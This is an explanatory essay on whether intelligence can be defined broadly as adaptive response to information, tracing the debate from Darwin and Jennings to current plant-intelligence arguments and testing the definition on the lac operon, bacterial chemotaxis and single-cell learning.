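# Can intelligence be defined as adaptive response to information in all living things?

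## The broad definition of intelligence and where it came from

In everyday speech and most of psychology, intelligence means the mental ability to reason, learn and cope with unfamiliar problems, which people have in different amounts. Some biologists and philosophers define it more broadly, as the capacity to sense, process and respond to information adaptively, meaning in ways that tend to improve survival or reproduction. On this definition, a bacterium that swims towards food is intelligent, and so is a plant that puts out more roots in dry soil. Some of the definition's defenders think that all living things are intelligent.

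### The published wordings

Most later versions of the broad definition go back to David Stenhouse's 1974 book on the evolution of intelligence, written for readers interested in animals, which defined intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior within the lifetime of the individual". *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* (Cvrčková, Žárský and Markoš, 2016) describes this definition as widely accepted among biologists. That seems overstated, since many biologists reject its implications.

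In 2003 Anthony Trewavas, a plant scientist at the University of Edinburgh, applied the definition to plants. Pecere (2026), in *Plant cognition after Darwin*, quotes the 2003 wording as "adaptively variable growth and development during the lifetime of the individual". Replacing "behavior" with growth and development makes sense, because a plant does most of what it does by growing. In the newest restatement, *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Trewavas (2026) returns to the word "behavior" and extends the claim to all life, writing that "Life itself is intelligent".

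Other authors define intelligence in terms of information or fitness, the biologist's term for success in surviving and leaving offspring. *The Intelligent Behavior of Plants* (van Loon, 2016) refers to "flexible adaptive information processing in order to optimize fitness under variable conditions". The philosopher Claudia Rosciglione, who does not think plants have minds like those of animals, reports the common functional sense of the word as "the capacity to modify behaviour to improve survival and fitness under real-world conditions" in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026). Even declared opponents such as Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, in *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), suggested treating intelligence generally as "the ability to receive and process information from the environment", and conceded that in this sense all organisms are intelligent.

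These wordings all define intelligence by what an organism does. None mentions neurons, thought or experience, so they can include plants and bacteria. They differ in other ways more than their users tend to admit. Taiz and colleagues leave out any benefit to the organism, while Stenhouse leaves out information but requires variation within an individual's lifetime.

According to Trewavas, Stenhouse included that last condition because students of animal behaviour in 1974 were still occupied with instinct, which many of them took to be rigid and inherited, and Stenhouse wanted a word for behaviour that was neither. Trewavas's examples fit this contrast rather awkwardly. A zebra runs from a lion, and an amoeba eats a cyst of the microbe *Euglena* but rejects a sand grain of the same size. Both responses are useful and depend on circumstances, but neither example shows that the individual's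 behaviour changed during its life. The word "variable" can mean that behaviour changes with experience or that it depends on the situation, and many more organisms show variable behaviour in the second sense. An older phrase, "profiting from experience", which Trewavas takes from the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings and treats as much the same idea, covers only behaviour that changes with experience.

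### Intelligence, cognition and sentience

Much of the confusion comes from two related terms, cognition and sentience. Cognition covers the processes by which an organism acquires, stores, processes and uses information, though some authors add stricter conditions, such as representation, an internal state that stands for something else and can misrepresent it. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain. Pecere recounts a similar distinction from the eighteenth century, when the physiologist Albrecht von Haller separated irritability, a living tissue's reaction without feeling, from sensation, which he placed in the nerves. Evidence that a plant reacts usefully to drought does not show whether the plant feels anything.

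Authors disagree about whether intelligence or cognition is the broader term. Taiz and colleagues use intelligence more broadly. They grant it to every living cell, and remark that one could even speak of intelligent organelles, but deny that plants have cognition or consciousness. Rosciglione at one point defines cognition as the integration of biologically relevant information, and intelligence as one manifestation of it, namely flexible problem solving where more than one response is possible. Yet in the conclusion, Rosciglione treats cognition as the stronger and more disputed thing to attribute to a plant. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier definition, under which anything intelligent is already cognitive. "Plants are intelligent but not cognitive" is therefore close to a truism in Taiz and colleagues' usage, but a contradiction if intelligence is a form of cognition. A fair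 amount of the published disagreement comes from such differences in definition.

### From Darwin to the intelligence test

The usual starting point is *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880), by Charles Darwin and his son Francis. The Darwins pressed, burned or cut one side of the tip of the radicle, a seedling's first root, and saw the part above the tip bend away from the injured side. The tip also reacted differently to a harder and a softer object touching it on opposite sides. They concluded that the tip "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". *Are Plants Intelligent?* (Holdrege and McAlice, 2024) notes that they made this comparison without using the word "intelligence". The Darwins also pointed out that plants have no nerves. Bolder views were available to them. The psychologist Gustav Fechner had argued in 1848 that plants have sensations, and the German Darwinist Ernst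 Haeckel believed in cell-souls. On Pecere's reading, Darwin stayed agnostic and based the analogy on behaviour and common descent alone. Taiz and colleagues object that shoot tips, leaves and fruits also steer the growth of other parts, so by the same reasoning a plant would have brains everywhere.

Darwin's younger associate George Romanes supplied an early definition, "the faculty which is concerned in the intentional adaptation of means to ends". Trewavas claims Romanes as a forerunner by reading "intentional" as "adaptive". That is a large change, since intention is exactly what a critic would say a root lacks. The word has not gone away, either: *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, from 2022, works with a definition that asks for "intentional and flexible behavior". (Critics accuse Trewavas of misquoting other historical figures as well, a charge that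 Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, rejects.)

Meanwhile, the French psychologist Alfred Binet argued in the 1880s, in *The psychic life of micro-organisms*, that mental life is present in the simplest cells and belongs to all living matter. Jennings was much more cautious in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). In the preface, he limited the inquiry to observation and experiment because, he argued, nobody can verify a claim that an animal is or is not conscious. He did discuss mind at the end of the book, and the neurologist Oliver Sacks quotes the best-known passage from that discussion in *the mental life of plants and worms* (2014). Jennings thought that if amoebas were large enough to meet in daily life, people would credit them with pleasure, pain and hunger "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". His remark describes how people attribute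 mental states, but it does not establish that they are right to do so for either amoebas or dogs.

### Jennings against Loeb

Jennings was writing partly against the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who held that plants and simple animals move by tropisms, automatic reactions to physical and chemical forces. In Loeb's account, when light falls more strongly on one side of a symmetrical animal, the two sides work unequally and the body turns until both receive the same amount. The animal then travels straight along the beam. Loeb's explanation of why a moth flies to a lamp is that it cannot do otherwise, and it does not involve the moth wanting or deciding to go there.

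Jennings objected that single-celled swimmers often do not behave this way. When *Paramecium* meets harmful heat or chemicals, it backs away, turns towards a side fixed by its anatomy, regardless of where the stimulus came from, and swims off again. If the new course is no better, it repeats the manoeuvre. Jennings called this trial and error. He also found that an organism could respond differently to the same stimulus depending on its internal state.

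Jennings had the stronger case on the facts about *Paramecium*. His case on intelligence was less conclusive, because a more complicated mechanism is still a mechanism, which Jennings never denied. Loeb's position also had a weakness, which Adee brings out in *A Radical New Proposal For How Mind Emerges From Matter*. Loeb eventually wanted to explain all animal behaviour by tropisms and looked forward to a "mathematical theory of human conduct". If human conduct is a tropism too, calling a root's bending a tropism does not show that it is unintelligent. The modern form of Loeb's reply avoids this problem by appealing to the behaviour's origin instead of its mechanism. Taiz and other critics, writing about claims of sentience in cells, call the behaviour "evolutionarily genetically hardwired", meaning that natural selection adjusted it over many generations and the individual learned nothing.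 That is a real objection to some versions of the broad definition, but not to Stenhouse's, which already required variation within an individual's lifetime.

### The test score and the revival

Psychology then gave the word a different meaning. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed "g", a single general ability behind performance on all mental tasks. A year later Binet, who had earlier written on microbes, worked with Théodore Simon to devise a series of tests to identify French children who needed special teaching. The tests spread, and the public came to understand intelligence as IQ. Abramson and McCarthy (2022), in *The Psychic Life of Micro-Organisms*, a review of Binet's early book, note that his work on microbes has become little known. Once intelligence meant IQ, the question of whether plants have it could hardly arise, because plants cannot take tests.

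Some psychologists were not satisfied with this. Anne Anastasi held that IQ tests measure scholastic aptitude, and that intelligence in general is a quality of behaviour that varies with the species and its surroundings. Robert Sternberg, a leading researcher on human intelligence, now defines intelligence as adaptation to real-world environments. Trewavas relies heavily on both, and concludes that definitions of intelligence have become so uniform that plant intelligence is no longer controversial. But human intelligence can serve adaptation without every adaptive response being intelligent.

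Before the revival in plant science, botanists had avoided the subject for years because the 1970s bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants* credited plants with mind-reading and a taste for Beethoven. A laboratory result drew Trewavas to it. Around 1990 his Edinburgh group found a way to track calcium inside living plant cells with aequorin, a protein that glows when it binds calcium. A touch changed the calcium level in about a tenth of a second, and the signal faded within half a minute, much as it does in animal cells. Trewavas was puzzled that such a slow organism had such a fast signal. In 2002 he argued in a short note in *Nature* that if intelligence means adaptively variable behaviour during an individual's life, then plants are intelligent. Critics can accept that conditional and still dispute the definition, or how much of a plant's behaviour varies in the relevant way.

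In 2006 a group of researchers launched "plant neurobiology", a name that drew a public protest from 36 plant scientists. The group's society later renamed itself after plant signalling and behaviour. Meanwhile, researchers in a programme called basal cognition began to look for the evolutionary roots of cognition in simple organisms, many of them without neurons. Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide, one of the programme's main advocates, sees cognition as a basic biological function like respiration. Lyon dislikes hedged terms such as "minimal cognition", which refers to the least a system must do to count as cognitive, and told Adee that cognition, like pregnancy, is either present or absent.

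### Who holds what now

Trewavas and van Loon defend the broad definition outright. *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective* (2023), by the Padua psychologist Umberto Castiello, asks whether plants are intelligent and answers "Yes, of course they are". Close allies include the philosopher Paco Calvo, who directs the Minimal Intelligence Lab in Murcia, and the developmental biologist Michael Levin, who describes the body's own cells as making decisions, though Levin and Lyon often prefer the word "cognition". Opponents include Lincoln Taiz and other plant physiologists, as well as cognitive scientists such as Michael Anderson at Cambridge. Anderson told Adee that intelligence needs mental representations, which an organism without neurons almost certainly lacks. Adee reports that Taiz thinks true intelligence requires a brain, but Taiz's 2019 article attributes intelligence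 to every organism. These views are consistent only if "true intelligence" has a second, narrower sense. Andrew Adamatzky, who records electrical activity in fungi, is sceptical for a different reason. He does not regard their behaviour as mere tropism, but he objects to the phrase "fungal intelligence" because science has no good definition of intelligence.

### Why the question is open

Evidence of flexible behaviour without neurons has grown since 2000. Adee describes a study in which the small weed *Arabidopsis* altered its hormonal response according to the size of the caterpillar eating it, and experiments in which a slime mould, a single giant cell, found the shortest route to food through a maze. A 2020 attempt to replicate the most striking claim, that pea seedlings can learn by association, failed, though the claim's original proponents dispute that attempt. Still, the well-supported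 evidence is enough to show that "plants just react" is an inadequate description.

There is also no agreed standard for judging the evidence. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, catalogued at least 70 definitions of intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) seeks a definition that fits both people and machines. Chen finds that no definition is widely accepted and compares six families of them, including those based on IQ scores, problem solving, adaptation to an environment and the ability to predict.

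Chen borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's approach to choosing between definitions. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a sharper one, the replacement should be judged by how useful it is, not by whether it is correct. A useful replacement stays close to ordinary use, is exact, leads to new laws and tests, and is simple. Zoologists did well to stop calling whales fish, for example, even though this departed from ordinary use. By this standard, the broad definition of intelligence starts at a disadvantage, because few people would call a bacterium intelligent. To make up for this, it has to be exact and lead to discoveries that the term "adaptive response" would not have led to anyway.

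Four cases can be used to test this definition. A swimming bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* is a single cell that steers by chemical changes in the water around it. A pea plant has many cells but no neurons, and responds mostly by growing. In an ant colony every worker has a brain, but the colony finds food and divides its labour without any ant in charge, so the candidate for intelligence is the group. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, but hardly anybody wants to call it intelligent.

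## What sensing, information, processing and adaptive response mean

The broad definition is less exact than Carnap requires, mainly because its terms are ambiguous. Sensing, information, processing and response each have a weak meaning, which a great many things satisfy, and a strong one, which far fewer do. "Adaptive" is ambiguous in a different way, because it can mean that the organism adapted or that its ancestors did. A writer can easily defend the definition using the strong meanings and then apply it using the weak ones.

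### How a bacterium changes its diet

*Escherichia coli* can live on many sugars but prefers glucose. *Integration of transcriptional inputs at promoters of the arabinose catabolic pathway* recounts how the French biologist Jacques Monod grew bacteria in mixtures of two sugars and saw that some mixtures gave two bursts of growth with a pause between them. The bacteria used up the preferred sugar, stalled while they made the proteins needed to use the other, and then resumed growing.

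For lactose, those proteins come from three neighbouring genes, called the *lac* operon, that the cell switches on and off together. One gene encodes an enzyme that splits lactose, and another encodes a permease, a membrane protein that brings lactose into the cell. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* describes how the switch works. Without lactose, a repressor protein sits on the DNA beside the genes and keeps the cell from using them. The block leaks slightly, so a cell usually has a few copies of the enzyme and the permease. When lactose appears, these copies bring some in and turn a little of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzyme and permease in large amounts. More permease brings in more lactose, which yields more allolactose, so the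 switch reinforces itself.

Glucose overrides the response to lactose in two ways, both through one of the proteins that import glucose. This protein loses a phosphate group while glucose is coming in and keeps it when there is none. Without the phosphate, it blocks the lactose permease and stops stimulating production of cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule that the cell needs to use the lactose genes at full rate. So *E. coli* makes the enzymes in quantity only when lactose is present and glucose is scarce.

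### Sensing

On the weak reading, a thing senses whatever affects it. Few people say this outright, but Nakajima (2024) comes close in *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition*, which applies the word "cognition" to any change of state in relation to external states, including those of physical and chemical objects. Nakajima does not think that molecules are aware, and reserves awareness for systems that produce internal symbols of the outside world, which may include bacteria. In this sense of cognition, a stone that warms in the sun has it, and so does an *E. coli* cell whose chemical reactions all speed up in warm water, whether or not any part of the cell is there to register temperature.

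The strong reading requires a receptor, a part that responds to one feature of the surroundings and that evolved at least partly because its response is a useful signal. The *lac* repressor fits this well, although it detects lactose outside the cell only indirectly, by responding to allolactose, which the cell makes from lactose. The glucose signal fits less well, because the protein that provides it also helps transport glucose. Requiring a "dedicated receptor" to do nothing else seems too strict, since *E. coli* would then have no receptor for glucose here.

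### Information

The weak reading of information comes from the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 worked out a measure for telecommunications. It is purely statistical. A response carries information about a signal if observing the response reduces uncertainty about the signal, and the amount, the mutual information, is

MI(R;S) = Σ p(r,s) log₂ [ p(r,s) / (p(r) p(s)) ]

Here p(r,s) is the probability that response r and signal s occur together, p(r) and p(s) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over every combination of r and s. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

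Suppose that glucose is always scarce, that lactose is present half the time, and that a cell's enzymes are either on or off. Whether or not lactose is present, the enzymes are in the right state nine times in ten. The two matching combinations (lactose and on, no lactose and off) then have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two mismatches 0.05 each. If signal and response were unrelated, every combination would have a probability of 0.25. The matches contribute 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.76 bits, and the mismatches 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.23 bits, for a total of 0.53 bits. The total would be 1 bit for a cell that was always right and 0 for one that switched at random.

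A mutant that made the enzymes only when lactose was absent would also score 1 bit, because its enzymes would indicate perfectly whether lactose was present outside. The enzymes would be useless to the mutant. Mutual information measures how reliably two things go together, and it would have the same value if the sugar depended on the cell.

This measure is exact, and biologists use it, but the result depends on how often each signal occurs in nature. If lactose were present only one per cent of the time, even a perfect switch would carry just 0.08 bits. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation*, a study of how yeast responds to stress, treats these frequencies as unknowable. Researchers therefore often estimate a channel capacity, the most information that a pathway could carry given the best possible mix of signals. *Individual yeast cells signal at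 different levels but each with good precision* estimates this capacity at more than 3 bits for a single yeast cell responding to a pheromone, which in principle is enough to tell eight concentrations apart.

However, the measure also applies to nonliving things. *Biological efficiency in processing information* (Brody and Trewavas, 2022) applies it to cases with no sender and no purpose-built channel, such as sunlight reaching a plant. Its example is dodder, a parasitic plant whose seedling sweeps around in circles until it detects airborne chemicals from a host. Before that, the host could lie in any direction. Afterwards, some directions are much likelier than others, and the drop in uncertainty measures the information gained. A seedling that narrowed the full circle to one quarter would gain two bits. The paper then describes a quantum particle in a field of light in the same terms,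 as extracting information about its surroundings. It is odd that Trewavas, who holds that life itself is intelligent, co-wrote the paper, because nothing in the mathematics limits the measure to living things.

The strong reading requires information to be about something and the organism to use it. *Intelligence as information processing* (Gershenson, 2021) points out that Shannon could ignore meaning because sender and receiver had agreed on it beforehand. It suggests, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of information lies in how agents use it. *Living is information processing* (Farnsworth, Nelson and Gershenson, 2012) makes this idea of use more precise by defining "functional information" as the part of a thing's structure that helps the system containing it to persist. For example, two keys that have different tiny scratches but open the same lock have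 the same functional information.

This excludes the mutant with the backward switch, but it may still be too broad. A tough cell wall's structure also helps a bacterium to persist, yet the wall is not about anything. The difference seems to be the possibility of error. Laboratories often switch on the *lac* operon with TMG, a synthetic molecule that resembles lactose closely enough to release the repressor but that the cell cannot digest. The cell then makes enzymes for a sugar that is not there. It seems natural to call this a mistake, but it can only be one if the repressor's state is in some sense about lactose. It is less clear whether that is enough for representation.

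Under Gershenson's own definition, an agent is intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", the degree to which it fulfils its goals. Because an outside observer decides what those goals are, no behaviour is intelligent in itself. The biological definition avoids this problem by fixing the goal as survival and reproduction, which do not depend on the observer.

### Processing and response

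On the weak reading, a single chain of reactions counts as processing. For example, allolactose binds the repressor, the repressor releases the DNA, and the genes turn on. Farnsworth and colleagues count any logical combination of information that produces information as information processing, and they apply this to everything from molecules to the whole living world.

The strong reading requires several signals, combined with some stored trace of the past. Rosciglione is stricter than most and attributes cognition only to organisms that integrate several signals according to context, select flexibly among responses, use information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response description cannot capture. The *lac* operon partly meets the first and third of these criteria. It combines two signals by a definite rule, responding when lactose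 is present and glucose is absent. Its self-reinforcement also works as a crude memory, since a cell already full of permease will take in lactose at concentrations too low to switch on an uninduced cell. Two genetically identical cells in the same fluid can therefore be in different states because of their pasts.

Rosciglione warns, though, that a lasting physiological change is not enough to count as learning. The stored trace must also alter later behaviour in a way that meets some independent test for learning, and the permease does not clearly do this.

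In the weak sense, a response is any change in the body, including a cell's swelling in fresh water. In a stronger sense, it is behaviour selected from alternatives. Cvrčková and colleagues define behaviour as the observable consequences of an organism's choices, and they count adopting one of at least two possible fates as a choice. They do not mean that a mind is involved. They explicitly include genetically wired switches whose probability of flipping depends on outside stimuli and on the system's history, so the *lac* operon clearly qualifies.

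But "choice" implies more than this. On a more demanding reading, several responses must be open to the organism in the same circumstances, and something about their likely results must determine which one occurs. An *E. coli* cell does not meet this standard. Apart from chance, it would respond differently only if its surroundings or history were different, and nothing in the cell compares the results of making the enzymes with those of not making them. Animals do not always meet the standard either. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* gives the example of a cat's final leap, which runs to completion once begun, so the cat misses if the prey moves unexpectedly. On the demanding reading, the cat selects a response when it starts to jump but not while it is in the air.

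### Adaptive: the lineage and the individual

Trewavas uses "adaptive" in the evolutionary sense, for whatever improves the chances of survival, and complains that readers often take the word to mean mere adjustment. The complaint is fair, but this definition specifies only what counts as a benefit and doesn't explain how the response came to fit the circumstances.

One answer is that the lineage adapted. Cells that made lactose enzymes only when they could use them presumably wasted less than cells that made them all the time, and left more descendants. No cell had to work anything out. Regulation of the operon still varies among strains of *E. coli*, so selection can still act on it, and *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* suggests that this variation may reflect different selection pressures on different populations. Nakajima objects that the theory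 of natural selection explains only how adaptations spread: "Natural selection tests adaptations, it does not produce them." This is true of any single step, but over many steps selection determines which variants are around to undergo the next change, as Nakajima more or less concedes. It is therefore still reasonable to say that the lineage adapted.

The other answer is that the individual matched its own behaviour to its circumstances. A rat does this when it eats a new food, falls ill and afterwards avoids that food. It inherited the ability to learn from illness, but its ancestors need not have encountered the food.

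Stenhouse used the phrase "within the lifetime of the individual" to distinguish the rat's kind of adjustment from instinct. *In Defence of Behaviourism* (Southon, 1977), a master's thesis written against Stenhouse's theory, quotes it at length. According to the theory, intelligence depends on four factors: efficient senses and movements, a memory store, the ability to abstract and generalise, and a "P-factor", the power to postpone or withhold an instinctive response so that a more suitable one can replace it. Stenhouse even grouped conditioned reflexes with instinct, arguing that a dog trained to salivate at a bell "cannot not respond" to it.

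Southon replies that Pavlov's own experiments showed a trained dog may stop responding to the stimulus, and may respond to others it was not trained on. Southon also finds the P-factor empty, because attributing an animal's restraint to a power of restraint explains nothing. Both criticisms seem right, but they concern how intelligence works and do not undermine Stenhouse's notion of what it is. Stenhouse's model of unintelligent behaviour was a response that reliably follows its trigger. Trewavas adopted the one-line definition without the P-factor, which made the definition much more permissive.

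Does a genetically fixed but conditional response satisfy the phrase, then? That depends on what has to vary. In the *lac* operon the response varies, since a cell that lives through the end of the glucose makes few enzymes before the change and many after it. Taken literally, Stenhouse's words cover this. (They fit bacteria awkwardly in any case. A bacterium ends its life by dividing, and its daughters inherit its permease, so the cell's memory can outlast the cell.)

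The rule that connects the sugars to the enzymes, by contrast, stays the same throughout the cell's life. In a flask of TMG, a cell will keep making the enzymes even though they are useless there. The lineage could correct this error, because mutants that ignored TMG would save material and outgrow the others, but an individual cell cannot. The self-reinforcing switch does let earlier exposure to lactose change how the cell responds later. But it is better to treat this feedback as part of the inherited rule than as a revision of it, because the earlier exposure has this effect whether or not it did the cell any good.

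Genetic wiring does not rule out intelligence, since a rat's ability to learn is also inherited. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* separates "hardwired" responses, which are encoded by genes and inflexible, from "soft-wired" ones, which depend on a changing environment. The *lac* operon is both, because genes encode every part of it and its output depends on the environment. The useful distinction is between an individual that follows an inherited rule and one that also changes its rule in response to results.

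### Tanning and the knee jerk

Two responses of the human body show how differently the strong readings can apply. When ultraviolet light damages skin, the damaged cells release a hormone that prompts pigment cells to make more melanin, and over some days the skin darkens and gains a little protection. In the knee jerk, a tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, sensors in the muscle fire, and their nerve fibres excite the motor nerves directly, so the leg kicks. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* notes that this reflex crosses a single synapse (a junction between nerve cells) and does not require consciousness. Trewavas lists it and the eye blink among the only instinctual responses in people. Both responses satisfy every weak reading, so the table gives only the stronger ones.

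| Stronger reading | Skin tanning | Knee jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated receptor | Partly: pigment cells have receptors for the hormone from damaged skin | Yes: stretch sensors in the muscle |
| Information about something, which the body uses | Yes: about recent sun | Yes: about muscle stretch |
| Several signals combined with a stored state | Partly: the effects of exposure build up over days | Hardly: one synapse |
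| Response selected by its likely results | No | No |
| Individual's response varies within its life | Yes | Slightly, in strength |
| Individual revises the rule | No | No |

Tanning fits the definition of intelligence as adaptive response to information better than the knee jerk does, although hardly anyone would call skin intelligent. This is a problem for Trewavas, who counts a droughted plant's thicker cuticle, the waxy covering of its leaves, among its intelligent responses. A tan is also a protective change in the body's surface after exposure to a hazard. One solution is to require coordination across the whole organism, as Rosciglione does, which the droughted plant shows by also growing more root and less shoot. But Cvrčková and colleagues, reporting a 2009 survey, note that plant biologists, unlike animal biologists, were willing to count responses by parts of an individual as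 behaviour. Anyone who wants to include the responses of single leaves and roots would have trouble excluding those of skin.

The *lac* operon also combines more signals than the knee jerk does, even though the reflex uses neurons. This does not make bacteria more intelligent than people, because these readings classify individual responses. Under the broad definition, an organism has intelligence if at least one of its responses qualifies.

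### Which readings include everything alive

If every term is read in its weak sense, only "adaptive" excludes a stone warmed by the sun, which has no survival or reproduction to improve. If "adaptive" means that the organism's lineage adapted, the definition includes every living thing almost trivially. Farnsworth and colleagues hold that living is information processing. On that view, all organisms process information by definition, and no experiment on a bacterium could count for or against the claim.

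Requiring an organism to have receptors and use information excludes few organisms, because free-living cells in general have proteins that do what the *lac* repressor does. Requiring it to combine several signals with a stored state is stricter. *E. coli* does this, and many other free-living cells probably do too, but each case has to be checked. The most likely exceptions are bacteria such as *Buchnera*, which live permanently inside aphid cells and have lost most of the genes that their free-living relatives use for regulation.

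The requirement that the individual revise its rule excludes the *lac* operon, tanning and the knee jerk. Rats and dogs meet it, but experiments on learning must settle whether any plant or single cell does. Stenhouse set a higher standard, which required the ability to hold back a habit as well as an instinct. By Stenhouse's account, even a conditioned dog failed it when the bell rang.

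## Single cells

The *lac* operon gives a bacterium a useful response that the bacterium cannot correct. Some experimenters think that other single cells go further and learn. Chemotaxis, the way *E. coli* swims towards food, is the best case to start with because biologists understand nearly every step of it.

### How a bacterium climbs towards food

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims with several flagella, corkscrew-shaped filaments each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run" that lasts about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction. The cell cannot aim its runs, but it can delay the next tumble while conditions are improving. Runs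 in good directions therefore last longer, and over many runs the cell drifts towards food.

The cell compares concentrations over time because it is too short to compare them reliably between its two ends. It senses them with surface receptors, of which each cell has more than 10,000 according to *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015), a review that argues for bacterial cognition. Most of the receptors cluster at one end, where they control an enzyme called CheA. While the receptors are empty, CheA is active and passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes clockwise rotation, and therefore tumbling, more likely. Another protein keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal fades within a fraction of a second unless CheA renews it. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA slows down, less CheY carries phosphate,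 and the cell runs for longer.

With only these parts, a cell in evenly rich water would keep making long runs, as if conditions were still improving. A slower set of reactions, called methylation, prevents this. One enzyme steadily attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. A second enzyme removes them, but it works well only when CheA is active. After a rise in aspartate, CheA is less active, so removal nearly stops and methyl groups build up until they cancel the effect of the aspartate. The cell then returns to its usual rate of tumbling, although the aspartate is still there. The methyl groups are therefore a record of the recent concentration, and CheA's activity reflects how far the present concentration differs from it.

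The phosphate signal reaches the motors within a few tenths of a second. Methylation takes seconds to adjust to a small change and minutes to adjust to a large one. When researchers in the 1980s gave cells brief puffs of attractant, the tumbling changed as if each cell were comparing the last second with the three seconds before it. Lyon cites a study in which responses lasted from seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the protein, but the study could not observe them for longer than five minutes.

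In 2021 Henry Mattingly, Thierry Emonet and colleagues at Yale measured signalling and swimming in individual cells and calculated that a cell in a shallow chemical gradient gains about 0.01 bits per second, or about a hundredth of the information in a coin toss per run. The cells still climbed the gradient at least about half as fast as is possible with that little information.

Chemotaxis passes several of the stronger tests for the broad definition. The cell has dedicated receptors, uses the signals they detect, and combines the present signal with a stored trace of past ones. Over generations, natural selection produced this system, which changes how each cell swims from moment to moment.

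### Whether a few seconds of memory amount to learning

Lyon counts learning among eight capacities in a bacterial "toolkit", along with sensing, valence (treating a stimulus as good or bad), behaviour, memory, anticipation, decision making and communication. Lyon's evidence includes bacterial chemotaxis, which shows habituation (the response weakens when a stimulus is repeated) and sensitisation (the response grows stronger after a stimulus). Lyon also quotes the biochemist Daniel Koshland, who held that bacterial memory is "no less real or useful to the bacterium" than human memory is to people.

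Koshland was right that it is memory. Calling it learning is harder to justify, because the cell's return to normal tumbling is more like an eye getting used to a dark room. This adjustment is how the cell detects change, and it does not depend on the results of the cell's behavior. *E. coli* keeps swimming up gradients of certain molecules that resemble its food but that it cannot digest. The *lac* operon's response to TMG is the same sort of mistake, and in both cases the individual cell cannot correct it.

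Other bacterial traces last longer. Lyon describes a Dutch experiment in which *E. coli* spent 45 minutes short of phosphate, then an hour with plenty, and then ran short again. These cells began making a phosphate-scavenging enzyme faster than cells that had previously had only plenty of phosphate. During a shortage the cell makes more of the proteins that detect it, and some of these apparently remained when the second shortage began. Lyon also describes a study of *Bacillus subtilis*, which can form tough spores when it starves. After researchers moved the cells to a starvation medium, those from a lean broth kept growing, while those from a rich broth stopped growing and put off forming spores for many hours. Some effects of the earlier broth lasted up to 36 hours. But cells from different broths also carry over different proteins and reserves, so it is hard to distinguish memory from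 leftover supplies.

A yeast cell that detects a mating pheromone stops dividing and grows towards the source. If no partner turns up, it starts dividing again and afterwards ignores the pheromone. Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, attribute this memory to clumps of protein that persist in the cell. The individual cell changes its behaviour after a failure, although it could be following an inherited rule to give up after a certain time.

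### Bacteria that prepare for what comes next

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, the temperature rises at once, but oxygen runs out only later, in the gut. Lyon recounts an experiment that tested whether the bacteria use the warmth as a warning. Researchers warmed cells from 25 to 37 degrees without reducing the oxygen. The cells switched off many of the genes they need for using oxygen, as though they were about to enter the gut, and cooling them reversed the change. When the researchers then raised bacteria for many generations in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, this response to warmth weakened.

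A second experiment used the fact that the bacteria encounter lactose before maltose in the gut. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting maltose before any maltose arrives, but maltose does not switch on the lactose genes. Over 500 generations in which maltose did not follow lactose, the bacteria lost this early response, although they could still digest maltose when it came.

The research teams described their results as associative learning, in which an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has been paired with another. Lyon doubts that the results count as genuine conditioning and is wary of one team's further claim that bacteria have internal models of their surroundings. This caution seems right and could go further, because no individual bacterium learned to connect lactose with maltose. The connection built up or broke down over generations, as the *lac* operon's rule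 did. A cell that responds to warmth still meets Trewavas's version of the broad definition, but it inherited its ability to anticipate.

Lyon's argument for calling such behaviour cognitive doesn't depend on these two cases. Lyon points out that biologists study respiration wherever they find it, without asking how closely it resembles human breathing, and argues that they should treat memory and decision making the same way. This is a good reason to study bacteria but a weaker reason to apply the word "learning" to them, because biologists can recognise respiration in any species by its agreed chemical core, and learning so far has no agreed core.

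### Stentor's escalating responses

Larger single cells have a better claim to intelligence. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped pond organism, about a millimetre long, that attaches itself to a surface and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny beating hairs called cilia. Jennings squirted carmine, a powdered dye, at the mouth of *Stentor roeseli*. At first the cell did nothing, then it bent away. If the powder kept coming, it reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and after several contractions it let go of the surface and swam off. Once it had begun to contract, it contracted at the first touch of the powder and skipped the milder responses. Jennings argued that because the stimulus had stayed the same, something in the cell must have changed.

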